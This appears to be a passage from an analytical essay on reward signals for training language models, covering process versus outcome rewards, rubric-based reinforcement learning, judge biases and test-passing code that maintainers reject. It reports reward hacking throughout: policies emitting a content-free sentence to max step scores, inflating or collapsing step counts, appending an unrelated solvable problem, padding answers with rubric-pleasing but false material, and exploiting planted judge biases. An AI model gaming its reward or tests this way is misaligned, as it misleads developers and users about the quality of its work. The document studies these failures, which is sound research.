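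In the factorisation, suppose the chance of success starts at 0.2, rises to 0.7 after the solver adds and subtracts 4x², reaches 0.9 with the difference of squares and ends at 1. All three steps are correct, but they contribute 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Like the step rewards in Bowling and colleagues' method, these contributions add up to the change over the whole attempt, V_n − V₀.

V_n is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and V₀ is the same for every attempt at a given problem. So the contributions add up to the outcome reward minus a constant. They show where an attempt succeeded or went wrong without changing the criterion for success. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a related result, that any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward model.

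Rewarding steps for their contribution therefore can't correct a faulty measure of success. If the test uses only fractions like 16/64, crossing out the sixes contributes a great deal, because this invalid method gives the right answer, 1/4. Labels based on sampled continuations have this weakness because they count right answers regardless of how the model reached them.

A step's contribution is also a forecast, and it depends on which model finishes the solution. After the solver adds and subtracts 4x², a weak model might find the factors in one attempt out of eight and a strong model in seven out of eight. The same step would then get a label of 0.125 with the weak model and 0.875 with the strong one.

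This brings back the nonlocal objective. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an AI agent is correct, so developers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. For the screening report, they would need to know whether an hour spent searching trial registries led to a better funding decision. A judge can label the search as sensible without knowing that, but the label is then a prediction that the search will help.

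### Policies trained on step scores

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, using only process reward. They summarise the result as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, though their detailed results differ slightly between the two reward models. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 and accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. With the Qwen model, reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

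The policy trained on Qwen scores learned to write a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. That sentence contained no wrong step, so its minimum score was high. The policy trained on Skywork scores wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. Its average reward on new problems was 0.641, up from 0.246 before training. When the researchers had its solutions reworded without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest isn't good evidence of better reasoning either, because accuracy had hardly improved.

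On ordinary solutions, rewording had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02. Some of the difference may be due to model size, but it also fits the usual pattern of over-optimisation. Automated searches for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions worked well against the smallest reward model and much less well, or not at all, against the larger two.

These conditions were unfavourable because a policy this small solves almost none of these problems, so training had little correct reasoning to reinforce, and nothing in the reward depended on the final answer. The smaller Skywork model is also weak, scoring 36.4 on ProcessBench in Rahman's comparison. The experiment therefore shows that process reward alone can fail completely, but not how often it fails in normal use. *VeriGate* (2026) concludes only that relying naively on process reward models as the main reward is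 problematic. Liu and colleagues find that process reward models have a clearer advantage over outcome reward models when used to select or search among answers than when used to train a policy.

Rahman and colleagues had more success with a stronger reward model and a 7-billion-parameter policy first trained to imitate worked solutions. The policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained with an answer key. The reward model checked each step and wrote out its reasons, then gave a single verdict on the whole solution, which was used as the reward.

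The written explanations seem to have mattered more than the marks on each step. Training with a reward model that gave only a final verdict led to an average score of 33.5% across three tests. The average was 34.0% when the reward model also marked each step, and 41.1% when it explained its marks.

When Rahman and colleagues put step marks directly into the reward, the policy began to manipulate the number of steps. One version of the reward was

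0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

where n is the number of steps, k is the number the reward model accepts, and y is 1 if it accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps, which Rahman and colleagues call step inflation. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later on.

Even a tiny gain from adding steps can drive training. A failed solution with two rejected steps earns 0.358 if it has 19 steps and 0.379 if it has 39. But GRPO subtracts the average reward for the group of attempts from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the attempts earn 0.358 and half earn 0.379, their training signals are −1 and +1.

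Another version of the reward caused the opposite problem, step reduction. It divided the credit for each step by the number of steps in the solution, so a correct step earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution. It then compared each step's reward with the average over all steps from all attempts. If fifteen attempts have ten correct steps each and a sixteenth puts the whole solution into one correct step, every attempt earns 1 in total. After the comparison, however, the step signal at the start of an attempt is about 12 for the one-step solution and −0.8 for the others. The policy therefore learned to put whole solutions into a single step.

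A better scheme trained on a step only if the step's score agreed with the verdict on the whole solution. It reached 44.0% on the three tests, the best of the reward schemes, but solutions kept getting longer unless the scheme penalized step counts. Rewarding the whole solution with a single verdict also required safeguards. Before the researchers restricted the answer format, policies learned to append an unrelated problem they could already solve, and the reward model gave full marks for solving that problem.

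### How much outcome labels can teach

If policies can exploit step scores so easily, developers may prefer to reward only the result. Jia and colleagues address the traditional objection that one label per attempt contains too little information. They prove that, under standard assumptions about the data, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. They suggest that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

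A polynomial factor can still be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage of about n/ln n for process labels on chains of n steps, which is 6.7 for 20 steps, and reports the same ratio in an experiment. This is compatible with Jia's theorem, which allows a polynomial factor of that size.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, refine the comparison for offline learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of past attempts. Suppose a task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and we want a policy whose return is within ε of the best. Ignoring constants and logarithms, outcome labels require

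C · H⁴ / ε² attempts

where C measures how well the data covers what the best policy does. For example, if the best policy reaches some step and takes a certain action in 20% of attempts but the data contains this in only 1%, C is at least 20. Some tasks really do need a number of attempts that grows as H⁴/ε². With a reward for every step, the known lower bound is H³/ε². In the worst case, outcome labels therefore cost at most about H times as much, or 20 times for a 20-step task.

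Ren and Xie show that preference labels on whole attempts give the same main dependence on H and C, up to constants set by the comparison model. This supports training multi-step systems on ordinary comparisons, as long as the true objective is a sum of step rewards and the data covers the good options.

Many tasks succeed only if every step is right. Ren and Xie prove that learning such tasks from outcome labels can take twice as many attempts with each added step. If a task has 20 steps and two options at each, only one of them right, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. Almost every outcome label therefore records a failure, and it doesn't show which steps were wrong. Step labels would reveal the right option at each step within a few attempts. According to Ren and Xie's bound, a learner with only outcome labels needs at least 262,144 attempts to guarantee an expected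 shortfall below 1/8.

However, a trained language model does not choose at random. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, about 12% of its attempts succeed, which is enough to make outcome labels informative. The theorem matters for long tasks that the starting policy almost never completes.

Training on outcomes can also teach a model to examine steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a verifier that writes out its thoughts before predicting whether a solution succeeds. If the predictions are accurate, the solution offers no easier clue to the outcome, and the outcome depends closely on the steps, then the thoughts must contain information about which steps are correct. The last two conditions are doubtful in open-ended work. A confident tone may be enough to predict a report's rating, and a report can be good despite a weak step.

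### Right answers by shortcuts

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that checking final answers gives credit to bad methods. They examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, using a panel of language models to identify shortcuts such as guessing a formula or generalising from a few cases. They found shortcuts in 8.2 to 44.1% of the solutions with correct answers, depending on which model wrote them. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the share with shortcuts rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 37.4% on the hardest set.

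These percentages are better read as rough estimates than as lower bounds, which is what Ren and colleagues call them. The panel agreed with human experts about 75% of the time, missing 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagging 17% of clean solutions. Ren and colleagues base their claim on the panel having missed more than it wrongly flagged. But if those error rates held everywhere, the panel would flag too many solutions whenever fewer than about 30% actually took shortcuts. The error rates clearly vary, however, because the panel flagged far fewer than 17% of the easy solutions.

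In a second experiment that supports the main finding, Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up. With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Much of the lost score had therefore come from shortcuts. These experiments evaluated models without training them, but a reward based on the same answer checks would reinforce the same shortcuts.

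Checking the steps for errors might not catch the shortcuts. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the number theory the problem was meant to test. Yet each step is valid, and the match proves the answer because a number has only one prime factorisation, so the shortcut does no harm to someone who just needs the factors. A shortcut is worse for a chemist whose model recalls a likely compound and checks it against a single measurement. Even if the answer is right, the check hasn't ruled out other compounds, and the same method may fail on the next sample.

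## Checklists and tests as measures of a whole piece of work

A developer could write the chemist's missing check as a requirement, such as "rules out other compounds that fit the measurement". Rubric-based training extends this idea to open-ended tasks. It gives each prompt its own rubric and trains the policy on the weighted total of the verifier's verdicts on each criterion. The score can be wrong if the verifier misjudges a criterion or the rubric omits something that matters.

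### Scoring an answer against a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

R = [ Σ₊ w · g + Σ₋ |w| · (1 − g) ] / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The sum Σ₊ covers criteria with positive weights, which describe features of a good answer. The sum Σ₋ covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, so an answer earns points by avoiding them. Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1.

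*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a 16-criterion rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation of the elbow. The table uses shortened versions of four of these criteria. Its weights and its penalty for false claims are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the injury is most common from age 1 to 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
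| States that the peak is between ages 2 and 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Has a section titled "Upper Age Limit" | 2 | No | Yes |
| Contains the exact phrase "ligament laxity" | 2 | No | Yes |
| Makes a false medical claim | −3 | No | Yes |

The short answer gives only the two age ranges. It scores (5 + 3 + 3)/15, or 0.73. The long answer adds the section and the phrase, but also falsely claims that a child who has had the injury once can't get it again. It scores (5 + 3 + 2 + 2)/15, or 0.80, although that claim could mislead a parent. If the penalty for that claim were −5 instead, the short answer would score higher, 0.76 to 0.71.

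The full rubric also rewards a brief and direct answer, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and using each of two technical names twice. Most of these criteria are reasonable on their own, but a policy that tries to meet all of them will write much more than the question needs.

### Credit the answer didn't earn

To study verifier errors separately from gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with one run in each domain using a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and one using a strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both domains.

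Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had just started to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier | Newly credited criteria rejected by the panel, medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rising figures don't necessarily mean that the verifier is making more mistakes. Suppose a policy gains 60 points of deserved credit and 40 points of undeserved credit in one stretch of training, so 40% of the gain is undeserved. If the deserved gain drops to 20 points in a later stretch and the undeserved gain stays at 40, the undeserved share rises to 67%.

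In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising. This policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Much of the training with the weak verifier was therefore wasted, and some of the early gains were lost, but the policy still ended better than it started on these measures.

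Within each domain the runs differed only in the verifier, so this is causal evidence that a weaker verifier produces a worse policy. But each setting had only one run, so chance may account for some of the difference. The problem also occurred in larger policies with 14 or 32 billion parameters, where the share of undeserved medical credit again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In 36.0% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by listing two anatomical factors when the criterion required three. In 34.6%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general topic match in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

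A panel of three leading models is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a cheaper signal of when to stop. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, it correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in that reward. But it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect problems the rubric doesn't cover.

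### Planting a bias in the judge

A real verifier has many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a policy's behaviour to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that adds one known bias at a time. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds a chosen feature in the answer. The feature can be certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format.

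Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bonus on instruction-following and on medical prompts, for a total of eight runs. In six runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the unbiased score stalled or fell. In the other two, it did not learn to use blessings in instruction-following or the special format in medicine. They suspect that these features were too rare in those domains for the policy to discover in the time available.

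The table gives the scores on a test from the same domain as the training.

| Training reward | Instruction-following | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Unbiased score | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Plus a bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Plus a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Plus a bonus for format | 27.3 | – |
| Plus a bonus for blessings | – | 43.2 |

Every policy that exploited a bonus did worse than the one trained on the unbiased score, and four of the six did worse than the starting model. Since only the bonus changed, the bias caused the worse results. We can't infer from the experiment how much worse results would be with an ordinary verifier, because Wang and colleagues chose the bonus themselves and made it easy to collect.

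Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and it started sooner when the favoured feature was already common in good answers. In the instruction-following runs, the odds of finding the favoured words were slightly higher among early successes than among early failures, and exploitation began at step 116. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high among successes as among failures, and exploitation began at step 478. This is a correlation across six runs, but it is a reason not to treat several hundred steps without exploitation as proof that a verifier is safe.

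### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same targets at every step, and some criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across thousands of prompts. A policy can satisfy that criterion on all of them by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains.

Yang and colleagues observed the results in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained with rewards from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to prompts outside the training data. In the largest medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell by about 22 points from a peak of 67.5%. Late in training, the science answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all reached the length limit.

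The proposed remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward only on steps that include that criterion. Averaged over many random selections of criteria, the effect of dropout is only to rescale the difference between an answer's raw score and the group's average, and GRPO's rescaling cancels that. Any benefit must therefore come from the noise that dropout adds, which is greatest for answers whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion.

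The table shows the average gold score between steps 400 and 600.

| Domain and policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

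The science results are fairly convincing because dropout helped at every size and at both rates. The medical results are much less convincing. The biggest medical gain, from 23.2 to 26.2, comes from a setting that Yang and colleagues ran twice, and the other run averaged only 23.1. Chance variation between runs may therefore be as large as the effect.

Dropout also slows the decline without stopping it. In the largest science runs, the peak gold scores were similar, but the score then fell 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, about ten points above the average late in training with dropout, so dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell where the peak is.

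Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because one copy may survive when another is removed. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which removes the shared requirement half the time. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six of their main comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain came from the same medical setting that was run twice. In the other pair of runs, block dropout did worse, scoring 25.1 against 26.2 for ordinary dropout.

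### Correct marks on an incomplete list

Dropout and better verifiers can't add reward for a quality that the rubric omits. To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier with those from the starting model, an instruction-tuned chatbot with no rubric training. The three panel models judged the pairs with the rubric and again without it.

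Raters preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric on a 1-to-7 scale.

| Quality | Starting model | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
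| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions given to the judges without a rubric affected the result. The judges had to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the starting model, whose answers were about a third as long. The preference for the starting model was also much weaker on HealthBench's questions, where the judges chose it in 57% of the pairs that had a clear winner.

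Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' contents explain the decline. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, 90.2% of the total weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

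With those weights, the gain in presence criteria added 0.902 × 14.9, or about 13.4 points, to the reward. If the policy had failed every other criterion, it would have lost only 0.086 × 51.6, or about 4.4 points. The policy therefore had far more incentive to add material than to check it.

Across checkpoints for the same prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The fraction of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the extra false claims seem to come from making more claims overall.

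The comparison is between one model before and after training, so training clearly changed the answers. The explanation in terms of presence and absence is supported only by a correlation. Testing it would require training the same model on rubrics with different weights or added penalties, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for later work.

### Whether a panel can stand for true utility

These experiments use the judgments of strong models as a stand-in for true utility. But when the same three models judged the same pairs of medical answers with and without a rubric, their majority verdicts matched in only 27.8% of the pairs with a clear winner. The models were equally capable both times, so the difference came from their instructions. Someone still has to decide what a panel of models should look for, and that difficulty is what led developers to write rubrics.

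A panel is more trustworthy when it checks one criterion at a time. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several models with experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail decisions in each domain, using an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, within the range of agreement between human experts. The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

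The strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it matched the experts as well as the panel did. When the verifier credits a criterion that the panel rejects, there is little reason to assume the panel is right. Some of the remaining 15 to 28% of supposedly undeserved credit may be disagreement between equally good graders. This also weakens Mahmoud and colleagues' claim that their figures are lower bounds. The comparison used other rubrics and answers from older models, so it can't settle the question for the answers in the training runs.

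It is safer to rely on the trend in a gold judge's scores than on their level. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift the judge's whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the training verifier's score rises. A bias that grows as the answers change could cause such a fall, for example if the judge penalized lists more heavily as they got longer. Like Gao's gold model, a panel also can't detect a fact that the text doesn't contain.

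### Tests and the people who maintain the code

In software, an automatic score can be compared with the judgment of maintainers, who know the whole project, decide which changes enter it, and deal with the consequences. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The changes attempted to fix real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts an issue as solved if the change passes a set of tests.

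Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR needed a baseline. It mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. They accepted 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

Judging from the number of changes reviewed for each model, the tests passed about 56% of the models' attempts. The maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 35 points lower, or roughly 21%. After the adjustment, the gap was 24 points, and maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. With only 47 human changes, the baseline could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but across that range the adjusted gap would still be about 18 to 30 points.

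The opposite mistake, in which a valid change fails the tests, seems to have been rare. When the maintainers looked at changes that had failed, they found a valid one for only one issue in 27.

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some fixed the issue but broke other code, and some passed the tests without fixing the issue. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the newer Claude 4 Opus, acceptance barely rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality.

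METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the acceptance rates are out of date, though test results may still differ from maintainers' judgments in the same way.

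An earlier METR comparison, from 2025, covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code. Its tasks were much larger than those in the newer study. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

### Finished research that doesn't answer the question

A research project is harder to test than a 17-line change. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper covered the personas that language models adopt, and the other covered how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data used to build a model for tables. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work,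 acting as conference reviewers.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to patch one software bug, and they also extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

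Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents began with ideas much like the original authors' but abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, which failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Its reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The individual experiments ran properly, but they couldn't support that conclusion.

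Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, so cheating doesn't explain the failure. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the results contradicted them, and supplied code to reproduce every figure.

The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments throughout, and in about fifteen rounds their own reviewing model never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made, including one about the hand-picked data, but listed them beside numerous minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in using such reviewers as a training signal, but because both papers were bad, they can't tell whether the model's rejections reflected the quality of the work or whether it would have rejected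 anything.

Two papers are a very small sample, though a further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are far enough from acceptance that a modest bias probably wouldn't change the verdict. The study is evidence that agents can complete the steps of a task without producing a worthwhile result. It doesn't test what rubric training does to a policy, because the agents weren't trained on a rubric for these tasks.

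### Value a longer list could capture

People could have written down much of what these scores missed. The judges without a rubric in Mahmoud's experiment used a list of five general qualities, so someone had already described what the scores missed. A project's coding standards are usually available too, and a maintainer who finds that a change breaks other code can add a test for it. Both of the agents' research papers ran onto a tenth page, which broke a simple written limit of nine.

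Other value depends on how the parts of the work fit together. In the example of two modules that exchange dates, criteria that score each module separately cannot reward a match, but the criterion "both modules use the same convention" can. This approach works for any fault that someone can foresee, although the list soon becomes long because a project with 20 parts has 190 pairs that might conflict.

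A criterion can also cover the whole work, for example "the experiments are capable of answering the question". Such a criterion is easy to write but hard to check, because the verifier has to read the entire project and form the kind of overall judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace. This replaces an omission in the rubric with a possible error by the verifier.

Adding up the criteria can also give a high score to a paper with a fatal fault. A paper that meets 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria scores 0.95, even if the one it fails is about its experiments. Developers can prevent this by giving no reward unless the paper meets that criterion, but they have to know in advance which faults are fatal. The agents' AI reviewer found the fatal faults but did not distinguish them from the trivial ones.

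The evidence is therefore strongest for value that the criteria could have stated but omitted. Mahmoud's medical ratings and METR's rejections for poor code quality both support this. The evidence for value that appears only in the whole is much weaker. The best of it here comes from the research case studies, but the AI reviewer could describe most of the faults once the papers existed. To distinguish the two kinds of value, experts would have to write their criteria before seeing any work and then judge papers that met every one. If they still rejected many of those papers and couldn't state a rule that would have excluded them, the papers would lack the kind of value that no checklist contains.
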